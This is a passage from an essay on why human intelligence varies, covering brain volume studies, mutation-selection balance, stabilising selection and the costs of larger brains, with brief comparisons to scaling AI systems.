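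Buffering can hide genetic differences. Waddington heated fruit fly pupae and found that some grew wings without one of the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this over many generations. Eventually some flies lacked the vein even without heat. The variants responsible had probably been in his flies all along, with no visible effect under normal conditions. Biologists later got similar results by weakening Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold. The flies developed many kinds of deformities, depending on which hidden variants they carried.

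The human brain can also compensate for large faults. Some people are born without a corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and still score in the normal range on IQ tests. But nobody has measured how much buffering narrows the range of human intelligence. If the effect is large, people differ more genetically than their abilities suggest, and a narrow range would partly reflect robust development, making it poor evidence of how much better a brain could be.

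Chance, however, makes brains differ. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. That is too little to list the roughly hundred trillion connections in an adult brain, so the genome provides rules for growing them. Under these rules, growing fibres follow chemical trails, form too many connections and lose the ones they don't use. Random events affect where each fibre ends up, so even identical twins have differently wired brains.

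These accidents seem to matter little for overall test scores. The IQs of identical twins raised together typically correlate at about 0.85, while two scores from the same person correlate at about 0.9. The difference of 0.05 is a rough estimate of the share of variance due to accidents of development and to experiences the twins didn't share. That share corresponds to a standard deviation of about three IQ points. Chance could still have larger effects on particular skills, because those effects would partly cancel out in a total score.

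### Physical limits

Every human brain also has to work within the same physical limits, though not all of them apply to a computer.

An adult brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. These measurements are solid, but it is less certain that energy use kept brains from evolving to be larger, since it is only one of several ways a larger brain can hinder survival and reproduction. Computers need energy too, but their owners can buy more of it. A single AI chip can draw 1,000 watts, and the largest data centres draw hundreds of millions.

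Birth may also limit the size of human brains, a constraint computers don't have, but the evidence for this is weaker. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and for decades anthropologists thought that walking upright kept the pelvis too narrow for larger heads. Others now argue that birth happens when the mother's metabolism can no longer keep up with the growing fetus. In any case, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so the pelvis alone can't determine how large the adult brain will be.

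Wiring is a problem for both brains and computers. If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Brains avoid this by making most connections locally. Even so, among mammals the white matter, which is largely long-distance fibres, grows faster than the grey matter as brains get larger. A species with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. This pattern is well established, but we can't tell from it at what size the extra wiring would outweigh the benefit of more neurons. Engineers face a similar problem, because moving data between chips takes time and energy, but they have room to add more cables.

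The best understood limit is the speed of nerve signals. In fibres insulated with myelin, a fatty sheath, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the cross-section. In uninsulated fibres, speed rises only with the square root of diameter, so doubling it takes sixteen times the cross-section. Thicker fibres also push neurons further apart, and the extra distance cancels some of the gain in speed. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a computer would have to be as big as a continent before its internal delays matched the brain's.

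### Brain volume and test scores

Overall size is the easiest of the brain's settings to measure. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports brain volumes from scans of about 20,000 British adults aged 44 to 81. The mean was 1,168 cubic centimetres and the standard deviation 111, or 9.5 per cent of the mean. If a thousand such brains were ranked from smallest to largest, the 999th would be about 1.8 times as large as the 2nd, which is close to the ratio Wechsler gave for pulse rate using the same method. Part of the spread is the average difference between men and women, and within one sex the standard deviation is nearer 90.

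On Slate Star Codex, Alexander used brain size to suggest that the human range might be wide after all, but volume is a poor guide to a person's ability. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He judged the gap between the largest and smallest human brains to be about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but by his own figures it is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550.

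After allowing for age and sex, Cox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general cognitive ability. Volume therefore accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance in ability. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average for their age and sex would be expected to score about four IQ points higher.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Many choices about which studies to include and how to weight them are defensible, so the team tried a large number of combinations. Most reasonable combinations gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. The first study to use brain scans, on healthy men, had reported 0.51. The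 correlation is therefore real but modest, and early estimates were too high.

The link between brain size and intelligence is probably causal. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, note that the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, which rules out many differences between families as the explanation. Genetic data offer another test. If a larger brain raises intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence, but variants that raise intelligence needn't enlarge the brain, because they may work in other ways. In one comparison, all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as volume. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, 62 per cent affected volume in the same direction as IQ, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agreement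 among the brain-volume variants has weakened as larger studies have added more of them. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

Brain size alone can't explain the most able people. If every standard deviation of brain volume added four IQ points, a person would need about 1,000 cubic centimetres of extra brain, almost a second brain, to gain 45 points. The same rule would predict a gap of nearly six points between the average man and the average woman, but Cox and colleagues cite studies that find little or none. Other features of the brain must make up for the difference in size.

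Brain scans have not revealed any single feature that explains most of the variation in intelligence. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, measured volume, area, thickness and folding at almost 300,000 points on the cortex, using data from 38,379 people. The associations with general ability ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. We would expect this if people share a layout and differ in many settings, each with a small effect. But scans don't show individual connections, so the result doesn't rule out larger differences in fine wiring.

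Differences in human brain size offer some, but limited, evidence about enlarging AI systems. Developers can also enlarge a system without changing its design, but they may make it ten times larger, whereas one standard deviation of human brain volume is less than a tenth of the average. The human data cover too small a range of sizes to predict the effect of a tenfold increase.

### The puzzle of specific talents

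Specific talents are harder to reconcile with a shared design. Someone may learn mathematics, typing and a musical instrument quickly but be hopeless at drawing, despite having good eyesight, deft hands and a vivid visual imagination. The cortex has a similar structure almost everywhere and seems to learn in a similar way whatever the subject, so better settings ought to help with everything, and a fault in one region ought to impair more than drawing. Some good programmers also struggle with mathematics, yet computer programming is less than a century old, so evolution cannot have produced a gene for it.

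Practice explains some of this, because children put more time into the subjects they learn fastest, so a small initial advantage grows. But practice doesn't explain the initial advantage, or why some children learn to draw much more slowly than others who start at the same level.

The effects of thousands of variants don't average out completely, so a person's abilities are not all at the same level. According to *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, g typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in performance on cognitive tests. If the other 60 per cent consisted of independent influences on ten separate skills, a typical person's best skill would be about 18 IQ points above their general level, and their worst about 18 points below it. Someone of average general ability would then typically be in the top eighth of the population at their best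 skill and the bottom eighth at their worst.

This overstates the effect, since some of the 60 per cent is measurement error and related skills tend to vary together. Still, it shows that people can have lopsided abilities without having different designs. Each skill depends on its own mixture of settings, and people notice small differences because they judge talent by comparison with others. AI models trained on the same data from different random starting points don't seem to have talents, perhaps because developers seldom rank hundreds of near-identical models against each other on every skill.

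The calculation doesn't identify the settings. Talents tend to run in families, so genes probably influence them somewhat, but a variant that impaired a type of cell throughout the brain should affect far more than one skill. Nobody has yet found a biological difference that would impair a person's drawing but not their piano playing.

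## How harmful mutations maintain differences in ability

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* puts the heritability of general cognitive ability (g) in adults at 50 to 80 per cent. The paper also reports that people with higher g live longer on average, have better health, and are more attractive as partners. The high heritability is surprising if similar advantages held in the past, because natural selection should then have removed most of the genetic differences behind them, including the harmful variants that make some brains work slightly worse than others.

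One explanation for differences in ability is that mutation damages genes as fast as selection removes the damage. Biologists call this equilibrium mutation-selection balance, and a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how large the resulting differences should be.

### The balance for a single gene

Suppose each copy of a gene has a chance *u* of acquiring a harmful mutation in each generation. For a typical gene, *u* is very roughly one in 100,000. Having two damaged copies reduces a person's expected number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, and having one damaged copy causes a fraction *h* of that reduction. While damaged copies are rare, almost everyone who has one also has a working copy, so selection acts against each damaged copy with strength *hs*.

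Let *q* be the frequency of damaged copies. In each generation, mutation raises *q* by about *u* and selection lowers it by about *hsq*. If damaged copies are very rare, selection has little to remove and their frequency rises. If they are common, selection removes more than mutation adds. The frequency settles where the two are equal:

*u* = *hsq*, so *q* = *u*/*hs*.

If *u* is one in 100,000 and *hs* is 0.01, one copy in a thousand is damaged, and about one person in 500 carries a damaged copy. If *hs* is 0.5, only one copy in 50,000 is damaged. Mutations that do more harm are therefore rarer. They also disappear sooner, because the average mutation lasts 1/*hs* generations, which is 100 generations, or nearly 3,000 years, when *hs* is 0.01.

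The formula fails if one damaged copy does no harm. Selection can then act only on people with two damaged copies, and *q* settles at the square root of *u*/*s*. If *s* is 0.01, about 3 per cent of copies would be damaged.

### The whole genome

Each person has around 70 mutations that neither parent inherited, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*. Most do nothing. Estimates of *U*, the number that are harmful, vary, but one or two per person is a common figure.

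Each harmful mutation lasts 1/*hs* generations on average, so each person carries about *U*/*hs* of them. Similarly, a school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each for six years has 600 pupils.

If each mutation lowers a trait by an amount *a*, the average person loses *aU*/*hs*. Because each mutation is rare and people inherit most of them independently, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance in the number is therefore *U*/*hs*, and the resulting variance in the trait is *a*²*U*/*hs*.

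With *U* = 1 and *hs* = 0.01, people carry about 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The trait's standard deviation is 10*a* and the average loss is 100*a*, so the average person is ten standard deviations below someone with no harmful mutations. The table shows how the result changes with *U* and *hs*.

| New harmful mutations per person (*U*) | Strength of selection (*hs*) | Mutations carried | SD of the trait | Average loss | Average loss in SDs |
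|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.2*a* | 10*a* | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10*a* | 100*a* | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 14*a* | 200*a* | 14 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32*a* | 1,000*a* | 32 |

The balance changes slowly. If selection had stopped completely three generations ago, people in the second row would now carry 103 mutations instead of 100. So modern medicine and contraception, which have changed who has surviving children, can't yet have altered the load much.

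### Why the mutation-free genome is a doubtful ideal

Suppose that harmful mutations account for half the variance in IQ, and that the average person carries 100 of them. The standard deviation of their combined effect would then be 10.6 points, each mutation would lower IQ by about one point, and a person with none would have an IQ of about 206. No such person has ever lived, because the chance of carrying none is about one in 10⁴³. Even the person with the fewest among eight billion would carry more than 40.

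The figure of 206 assumes that the effects of mutations keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone could have measured them. Nearly everyone in the example has between 70 and 130 mutations, and the effects might add up within that range but not below it. If an old car has a hundred small faults, the first repairs will make it faster, but the last few may make no difference because the car is already going as fast as its engine allows. Mutations can also make one another worse, so that the hundredth does more damage than the first. In that case too, a mutation-free genome would produce less ability than the sum suggests.

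"Harmful" here means leading to fewer surviving children, and a harmful mutation need not lower intelligence. Some mutations that weaken the heart or the immune system may have no effect on the brain, and some may raise test scores. If 60 of the 100 mutations lower the trait by *a* and the other 40 raise it by *a*, the average loss is 20*a*. The standard deviation is still 10*a*, because the variance depends on *a*², which is the same whether a mutation raises or lowers the trait. A mutation-free person would then be two standard deviations above average instead of ten. We therefore can't infer from the spread of ability how far people fall short of a mutation-free genome.

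Some evidence suggests that random disturbances mostly lower intelligence. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research*, point out that brain injuries often reduce g and never raise it. But an injury is a much larger disturbance than a mutation that changes IQ by one point. The geneticist R. A. Fisher compared mutations to random turns of the knob on a microscope that is nearly in focus. A large turn almost always makes the picture worse, whereas a tiny one has nearly an even chance of improving it.

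### What determines the size of the differences

The variance is *a*²*U*/*hs*, where *a* is the size of each mutation's effect, *U* is the mutation rate and *hs* is the strength of selection. Doubling the mutation rate or halving the strength of selection doubles the variance, which raises the standard deviation by 41 per cent. Doubling the effect of each mutation doubles the standard deviation.

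In practice, the effect of a mutation and the selection against it are probably linked. If a mutation is harmful only because it lowers the trait, and each unit lost reduces a person's number of surviving children by a fraction *k*, then *hs* = *ka*. The average loss is then *U*/*k*, which doesn't depend on *a* because selection removes mutations with larger effects sooner. The variance is *aU*/*k*, which increases with *a*. A hundred mutations that each lower the trait by one point and a thousand that each lower it by a tenth of a point both reduce the average by 100 points, but the standard deviation is 10 points in the first case and about 3 in the second.

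*U* also depends on how many genes affect the trait, which geneticists call its mutational target size. With one new harmful mutation per 100,000 gene copies and *hs* at 0.01, a trait that depends on ten genes receives only 0.0002 new mutations per person, and one person in 50 carries any. A trait that depends on 10,000 genes receives 0.2 per person, and the average person carries 20. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* explains that the target includes genes that are the same in everyone today, if damage to them would affect the trait. A survey of existing differences therefore underestimates the target's size. *The evolution of personality disorders* counts about half of human genes as involved in the nervous system, so the target for mental traits is very large.

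The formula has no term for how hard it is to design a better brain. Two species with the same mutation rate, selection and effect sizes would have the same variation in intelligence, even if one already had the best brain biology allows and a simple mutation that had never occurred would double the other's intelligence. AI Impacts concludes that human variation reveals little about how hard intelligence is to improve, and Grace uses the theory to argue against the forecast that AI will pass quickly through the human range. A brain's tolerance of faults does affect variation, because it makes *a* smaller, but a tolerant design could be either easy or hard to improve.

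### Mental disorders

In psychology, this theory first became prominent as an explanation for mental illness. Schizophrenia is highly heritable, and people who have it have far fewer children than average, so its persistence is puzzling. Mutation in a single gene can't explain how common it is. If a disorder halves the number of children and one damaged copy of one gene is enough to cause it, the formula gives one affected person in 25,000. Schizophrenia affects somewhat under one person in a hundred. Mutation would have to act on 250 such genes to produce a rate of one in a hundred.

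Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, argue that the target is larger still: thousands of genes, most with small effects. They compare the route from genes to behaviour to a watershed, in which many small streams join into rivers. A mutation far upstream might slightly alter how cells respond to one chemical. Many such processes affect working memory, which, along with many other abilities, affects how well a person copes with everyday life. Traits far downstream collect the effects of mutations in many genes, so mental disorders can be common even though selection keeps each mutation rare.

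Keller and Miller compare this explanation with two others. One is that the variants did no harm in ancestral conditions. Chance would then have determined how common they became, and nothing would have kept the disorders as infrequent as they are. Keller and Miller also think the disorders are too disabling to have been harmless in any human society.

The other explanation is balancing selection, which maintains several versions of a gene because each does better in some circumstances. In regions with malaria, for example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against the disease, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Keller and Miller object that if a trait helps in some environments and harms in others, selection tends to favour genes that let everyone adjust to their circumstances, which would produce no heritable differences. The versions that balancing selection preserves are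 usually common, and in 2006 Keller and Miller thought psychiatric geneticists would already have found them.

That last argument is weaker now, because geneticists have since linked hundreds of common variants to schizophrenia, each with an effect too small for the studies of 2006 to detect. Common variants can exist without balancing selection, though. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* describes a version of the theory that includes genetic drift, the random change in a variant's frequency between generations. If a variant does very little harm, drift can make it common before selection removes it. The formula *u*/*hs* is reliable only when selection is strong enough to overcome drift.

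Several commentators accepted much of the case but disputed parts of it. Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common relative to other such non-mental disorders*, agree that mutation-selection balance at many genes mostly explains how common the disorders are, but they doubt that there was ever a paradox. *High mental disorder rates are based on invalid measures* (2006) argues that surveys count many people as disordered who aren't, which would make the rates to be explained too high. It adds that ordinary variation need not be mild disorder, and that a real disorder might arise from an unlucky combination of normal variants. Similarly, for intelligence, someone with 105 harmful mutations is not ill merely because the average person has 100.

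*Genes for susceptibility to mental disorder are not mental disorder* (2006) objects that Keller and Miller may have dismissed balancing selection too soon, and Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006) suggest it could work if the variants that make one person ill benefit relatives who carry fewer of them. Suppose a variant has 50 healthy carriers for every carrier who falls ill, and those who fall ill have half as many children as other people. The healthy carriers would need only 1 per cent more children than other people to make up for the loss, a difference no survey is likely to detect. If the benefit were slightly larger, the variant would keep spreading, so the explanation also needs a reason for the advantage to fade as the variant becomes common.

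In their reply, *An evolutionary framework for mental disorders*, Keller and Miller (2006) allow that neutrality or balancing selection may explain part of the risk of these disorders. They add cases without an equilibrium, such as arms races between species and helpful variants that are still spreading.

### Intelligence and personality

Penke and colleagues extended the theory to ordinary differences between healthy people. They propose that mutation-selection balance maintains differences in general intelligence, and that balancing selection maintains differences in personality.

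Penke and colleagues argue that personality differences persist because the best temperament depends on circumstances. A manipulative person may prosper in a large city, where victims don't know one another, but do badly in a village, where gossip spreads quickly. As long as people live in varied conditions, selection won't favor one level of agreeableness. Intelligence, by contrast, seems useful nearly everywhere. Penke and colleagues treat g as a trait affected by many genes, which reflects how well large parts of the brain and genome are working. This would explain why different mental abilities are correlated, since a mutation that slightly impairs neurons in general will impair all of them.

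Some of the twenty-two commentaries published with the original proposal questioned whether personality differences matter to selection. Penke and colleagues reply with a calculation from Keller and Miller. In human populations of the size typical in the past, drift outweighs selection only when a trait accounts for less than about 0.003 per cent of the differences in fitness, which means that the trait's correlation with fitness is at most 0.0055 (the square root of 0.00003). The few studies that have measured this correlation for personality found much larger values. The same reasoning counts against Tooby and Cosmides's suggestion that personality differences are side effects of a defence against parasites. The benefit of that defence would have to outweigh all of personality's effects on survival and reproduction, and Penke and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the suggestion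 directly.

Penke and colleagues also argue that if g reveals how many harmful mutations someone carries, people who prefer intelligent partners will tend to have healthier children, so the preference should be widespread. The psychologist Robert McCrae objected that people also say they want honest and considerate partners. Penke and colleagues answer that this preference vanishes when people choose someone for a brief affair, which suggests that it concerns living with a partner rather than genes. The preference for intelligent partners is weak evidence for the theory, because they are useful to live with too, and people could prefer them whatever the source of differences in intelligence.

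Partner choice, however, affects the size of the differences. The derivation above assumes that people inherit harmful mutations independently, but intelligent people tend to marry one another, which concentrates mutations in some families. If spouses' IQs correlate at 0.4 and heritability is 0.5, the standard formula for traits influenced by many genes gives an additive genetic variance 25 per cent higher than under random mating.

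The commentators Timothy Bates and James Lee proposed a rival account, in which much of the genetic variance in intelligence comes from helpful variants that are still spreading. Lee called the mutation-free genome a "Platonic ideal". Penke and colleagues concede that this ideal is an oversimplification and that the best genome changes over time, because farming, writing and larger societies have changed what people need their brains to do over the past 20,000 years. The timing is plausible, since a variant that gives each copy a 1 per cent advantage takes about 900 generations, or 25,000 years, to go from a frequency of 1 per cent to 99 per cent, and it adds to the variance while it spreads. Penke and colleagues doubt that such variants explain most of the differences in g, because mutations in so many parts of the genome can affect it that harmful ones must also accumulate. They leave it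 to future research to determine how much each source contributes.

### Predictions that could refute the theory

If mutation-selection balance explains most of the genetic variance in intelligence, many of the responsible variants should be rare, and the rarer ones should tend to have larger effects. Such variants are hard to find one at a time. A variant that lowers IQ by three points per copy and has a frequency of one in a thousand adds only 0.018 to the variance in IQ. Each of the 2,500 common variants in the earlier example added more than twice as much, with a tenth of the effect. It would take more than 6,000 of these rare variants to account for half the variance. Researchers therefore add up all the rare variants a person carries and check whether people with more of them score lower.

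Bates pointed out that geneticists already knew of several thousand rare variants with strong effects on intelligence. But these usually cause severe intellectual disability and explain little of the difference in intelligence between healthy people. For the theory to hold, there must also be many milder mutations.

Inbreeding provides another test. The child of first cousins has, on average, two identical copies of one sixteenth of all genes, inherited through both parents from a shared ancestor. If a harmful variant has a frequency of one in a thousand, one child in a million normally has two copies of it, compared with about one in 16,000 children of first cousins. These children carry the same number of harmful variants on average, but more of them are in pairs, so their average score should be lower if a pair does more than twice the damage of a single copy. If the effects added up,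 as in the worked example, inbreeding would not change the average.

Penke and colleagues consider this test more decisive than their earlier one, which relied on how much genetic variance comes from combinations of variants. Matthew Keller had objected that ordinary twin studies can't separate this variance from additive variance, and they agreed that the earlier test hardly distinguishes mutation-selection balance from balancing selection. Most kinds of balancing selection predict no harm from inbreeding. The exception is the kind in which people with two different versions of a gene do best, as with the sickle-cell gene, and it seems to be rare.

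Children of cousins tend to have lower intelligence, as the theory predicts, but families in which cousins marry may also differ in income and schooling. The best available evidence on personality comes from a comparison of children whose parents came from the same region with children whose parents came from further apart. The first group was less inclined to seek excitement and less open to experience. Penke and colleagues suspect that migration explains this, since adventurous people are more likely to move away and marry someone from elsewhere.

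The theory also predicts that children of older fathers should score slightly lower. The cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's life, and a father passes on roughly 1.5 more new mutations for each year of age. A father of 45 passes on about 30 more than a father of 25. If one new mutation in 70 is harmful and each harmful one lowers IQ by about one point, as in the example above, the expected loss is less than half a point. A researcher would need to test about 17,000 children of fathers of each age to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

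Older fathers also differ from younger ones in education and income, which could easily hide a half-point effect or create a false one. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* partly addresses this by controlling for the parents' own test scores. A large effect of fathers' age would count against this version of the theory, because so few extra mutations could hardly cause it. Finding no effect in a small study would mean very little.

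Early genetic tests conflicted. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* reports no association between that burden and cognitive ability, whereas *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* reports genetic contributions that studies of common variants had missed. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, raise the possibility that evolution has canalised intelligence, buffering it against mutations. If buffering halved *a* and selection against each mutation stayed the same, the variance would fall to a quarter. If selection instead weakened in proportion, people would accumulate twice as many mutations and the variance would fall only to a half.

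## Stabilising selection and the costs of higher intelligence

If a slightly cleverer brain needed more food or made birth more dangerous, people of average intelligence may have left the most descendants. Such stabilising selection could produce the same spread of ability as harmful mutations do, but it would have quite different implications for how much better a brain could be. It would also contradict the harmful-mutation theory's assumption that more intelligence always meant more surviving children.

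### How selection for the middle removes variation

Models of stabilising selection usually use a bell-shaped curve. If *z* is a person's value for the trait and *m* is the value that does best, the person's expected number of surviving children is proportional to

exp(−(*z* − *m*)² / 2*Vs*).

The square root of *Vs* is the width of the curve. Suppose that the best IQ is 100 and *Vs* is 2,500, which gives a width of 50 points. People with an IQ of 85 or 115 then have 4 per cent fewer children on average than people at 100. The reduction is 16 per cent at 70 or 130, and a third at 55 or 145. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured such a curve for intelligence in ancestral conditions.

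When the average is already at the best value, stabilising selection doesn't move it, but it still removes genetic variants. Take a rare variant that adds three IQ points. Someone who would otherwise have scored 110 now scores 113 and can expect 1.4 per cent fewer children. Someone who would have scored 90 now scores 93 and can expect 1.0 per cent more. The loss is larger than the gain because the expected number of children falls more steeply further from the best value. On average across carriers, each copy reduces the expected number of children by a little under 0.2 per cent. A variant that subtracts three points has the same effect, so selection removes rare variants at the same rate whether they raise or lower intelligence.

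In the earlier example, a person without harmful mutations would have had an IQ of about 206. But if selection favours intermediate intelligence, and new mutations raise and lower IQ equally often, a person without any rare variants would have a roughly average IQ.

### How much variation survives

New mutations replace the variants that selection removes. The balance from the previous section still applies, with a new value for the strength of selection. A variant that changes the trait by *a* costs about *a*²/2*Vs* per copy, so its frequency settles at the mutation rate *u* divided by that cost, which is 2*u* × *Vs*/*a*². A rare variant with frequency *q* adds 2*qa*² to the genetic variance. Multiplying out, the variance from one gene is 4*u* × *Vs*, and *a* has cancelled. Mutations with large effects contribute no more than those with small ones, because selection keeps them rarer in exact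 proportion. For *n* genes, the total genetic variance is

*VG* = 4*nu* × *Vs*.

This is the "house of cards" result from Turelli (1984), *Heritable genetic variation via mutation-selection balance*. It assumes that a new mutation has a large effect compared with the variation already present at that gene, and the name likens this to knocking down a house of cards.

If 1,000 genes affect IQ and each copy mutates once in 100,000 generations, one person in 50 has a new mutation that affects IQ (2*nu* = 0.02). If the environmental variance is 125 and *Vs* is 20 times that, or 2,500, the genetic variance is 4*nuVs* = 0.04 × 2,500 = 100. Heritability is then 100/(100 + 125), or about 0.44. At least with these inputs, mild selection and an ordinary mutation rate can produce roughly the heritability that twin studies find.

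The model gives implausible results with other inputs. If 10,000 genes affect IQ, the formula gives a genetic variance of 1,000, more than four times the total variance in IQ scores. To bring it back to 100, selection would have to be ten times as strong, and people 15 points from the best value would have 36 per cent fewer children. Selection that strong is hard to believe. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, cite a review of published studies across many species, which found that stabilising selection is often fairly weak.

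A more likely explanation is that selection removes many of these variants because they also do harm elsewhere in the body, for example by weakening the heart or the immune system. People with very high or very low scores would tend to carry more such variants and have fewer children, even if intelligence itself made no difference. Geneticists call this "apparent" stabilising selection. According to *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017), it remains unclear how much of the stabilising selection on human traits is of this kind. If most of it is, high intelligence was not itself a disadvantage.

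The formula also simplifies by assuming that the effects of variants add up, that the average sits exactly at the best value, and that the population is so large that chance doesn't matter. *Response of polygenic traits under stabilising selection and mutation* (2015) adds that such models also assume symmetric mutation and free recombination between genes. The number of versions of each gene matters less. Keightley's *Genetic variance and fixation probabilities at quantitative trait loci in mutation-selection balance* reports that later work, including Slatkin's 1987 model in *Heritable variation and heterozygosity under a balance between mutations and stabilizing selection*, confirmed that assuming two versions gives nearly the right variance even when there are more.

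The house-of-cards approximation fails badly when effects are small. In the worked case, a variant worth three points would have a frequency of 0.6 per cent, and one worth a single point would have a frequency of 5 per cent. For a variant worth 0.3 points, the formula gives 56 per cent, which contradicts the assumption that variants are rare. A variant adds most to the variance when its frequency is one half, and at 0.3 points per copy that maximum is 0.045. The formula predicts 0.1, more than twice that maximum. In a population of 10,000, random drift would also outweigh selection on any variant worth less than about half a point. Variants with small effects account for most of the genetic variance geneticists have found, so the formula is a guide to the role of rare variants but not a full account of human differences. According to *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing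 selection and mutation* (2014), it is still not obvious how much variation mutation and stabilising selection can maintain together.

### Inferring past selection from brain size

If selection affects how much a trait varies, it should be possible to infer past selection from that variation. Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, tried this with brain volume, which, unlike IQ, has a true zero. They measured the size of inherited differences relative to the trait's mean. To do this, they multiplied the standard deviation, as a percentage of the mean, by the square root of heritability. From 19 brain-scan studies, they got a standard deviation of 8.2 per cent of the mean and a heritability of 0.89, which gives a coefficient of 7.8.

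Biologists had found that this coefficient tends to be high for traits where selection always favours more, such as the ornaments that male animals display to females (a median of 9.9), and low for sexual traits under stabilising selection (2.8). The human brain's unadjusted coefficient is closer to the ornaments' figure, but it measures variation in volume, while most of the ornaments were measured as lengths. Volumes vary about three times as much as lengths, since a ball that is 1 per cent wider has about 3 per cent more volume. Dividing the brain's coefficient by three to make it comparable gives 2.6, close to the figure for stabilising selection.

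Among other organ volumes, the coefficient is about 10 for the lungs, 17.5 for knee cartilage, 25 for the thyroid gland and 27 for the heart's main pumping chamber. Miller and Penke found no organ whose volume varied less than the brain's, and concluded that brain size had apparently been under strong stabilising selection.

The coefficient holds up well. In the much larger UK Biobank sample, the standard deviation of brain volume within one sex is about 7.7 per cent of the mean, and even the lowest heritability among the studies used, 0.64, would only reduce the coefficient to 6.6. But variation this low is compatible with both weak and very strong selection, because in the house-of-cards formula the variance depends on the number of genes and their mutation rate as well as on *Vs*. If 1,000 genes affect brain volume, a coefficient of 7.8 implies that people whose brains were 100 cubic centimetres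 from the best size had about 2 per cent fewer children. If 10,000 genes do, they had 19 per cent fewer. Body height is another reason for caution. Its coefficient in Scandinavian samples is between 3.1 and 3.4, or about 10 when converted to a volume, so brains vary only a little less than bodies do.

The inference is weaker still for intelligence. Miller and Penke noted that their result was hard to reconcile with evidence that people have long preferred clever partners and benefited from being clever. If brain size and intelligence are closely related, selection can hardly have kept brain size stable while raising intelligence. But they used a correlation of 0.42 between the two, and the conflict mostly disappears at the much lower values found in the larger studies described earlier. Miller and Penke also point out that hunger, illness and lack of sleep quickly make people think worse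 while barely shrinking the brain. They came to doubt that brain size is a good guide to the genetics of intelligence at all.

### What a cleverer brain might have cost

One of their explanations for the low variation is childbirth. In a study from Zaire, 6.9 per cent of first-time mothers needed an emergency caesarean because the baby's head was too large for the pelvis. Without surgery, many of those mothers or babies would have died. This is good evidence that selection acted against large heads at birth, but not that it acted against high intelligence in adults, since most of the brain's growth comes after birth and genetic variants can improve a brain without enlarging it.

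Energy is a broader constraint, since it applies at every age. The brain accounts for about 60 per cent of a newborn's metabolism, three times the adult share. Comparisons between species suggest that this demand for energy limits brain size. For example, bats that hunt in open spaces, where finding prey takes little thought, have relatively small brains. *Toward a molecular biology of human intelligence* reports that the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, is the part of the human cortex that has grown the most relative to other primates and that uses the most energy at rest.

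Differences in brain energy use between people are small, though. If energy use rises in proportion to volume, a brain one standard deviation larger than average for a person's sex, which is associated with about four extra IQ points, needs another 1.5 watts. That is 32 kilocalories a day, or about a third of a banana. The difference could matter in a famine, but it is little energy for four points. Average brain size has fallen over the past 10,000 years, and Hawks (2011) argues in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* that selection favoured the reduction. If so, the disadvantages of a large brain sometimes outweighed its benefits, though this doesn't imply that people became less intelligent.

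Human babies could have had smaller heads if more of the brain's growth had come after birth. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that a longer childhood was far riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is today, because children who matured later were more likely to die before reproducing and needed feeding for longer. This is plausible, but they give no measurement of the risk. The brain reaches about 95 per cent of its adult size by age six, so most of childhood is not spent growing it. If higher intelligence requires slower maturation, the later years must be needed for learning.

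Cleverer people might also have started families later. If 2 per cent of young adults died each year, someone who waited three more years would be about 6 per cent less likely to live long enough to have a child. As evidence, Bostrom and Sandberg cite the negative correlation between IQ and fertility in many modern societies. But modern people with high IQs spend longer in education and have reliable contraception, so their fertility is very weak evidence about the choices foragers made.

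The evidence that higher intelligence raises the risk of mental illness is mixed. Genetic variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a slightly higher risk of autism but a slightly lower risk of schizophrenia. If psychiatric side effects had held intelligence back, we would expect most disorders to follow the same pattern as autism. Single genes can also have mixed effects. The ε4 version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect a child's mental development. Alzheimer's mostly develops after people have finished having children, when selection is weak.

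### More of an ability can be worse

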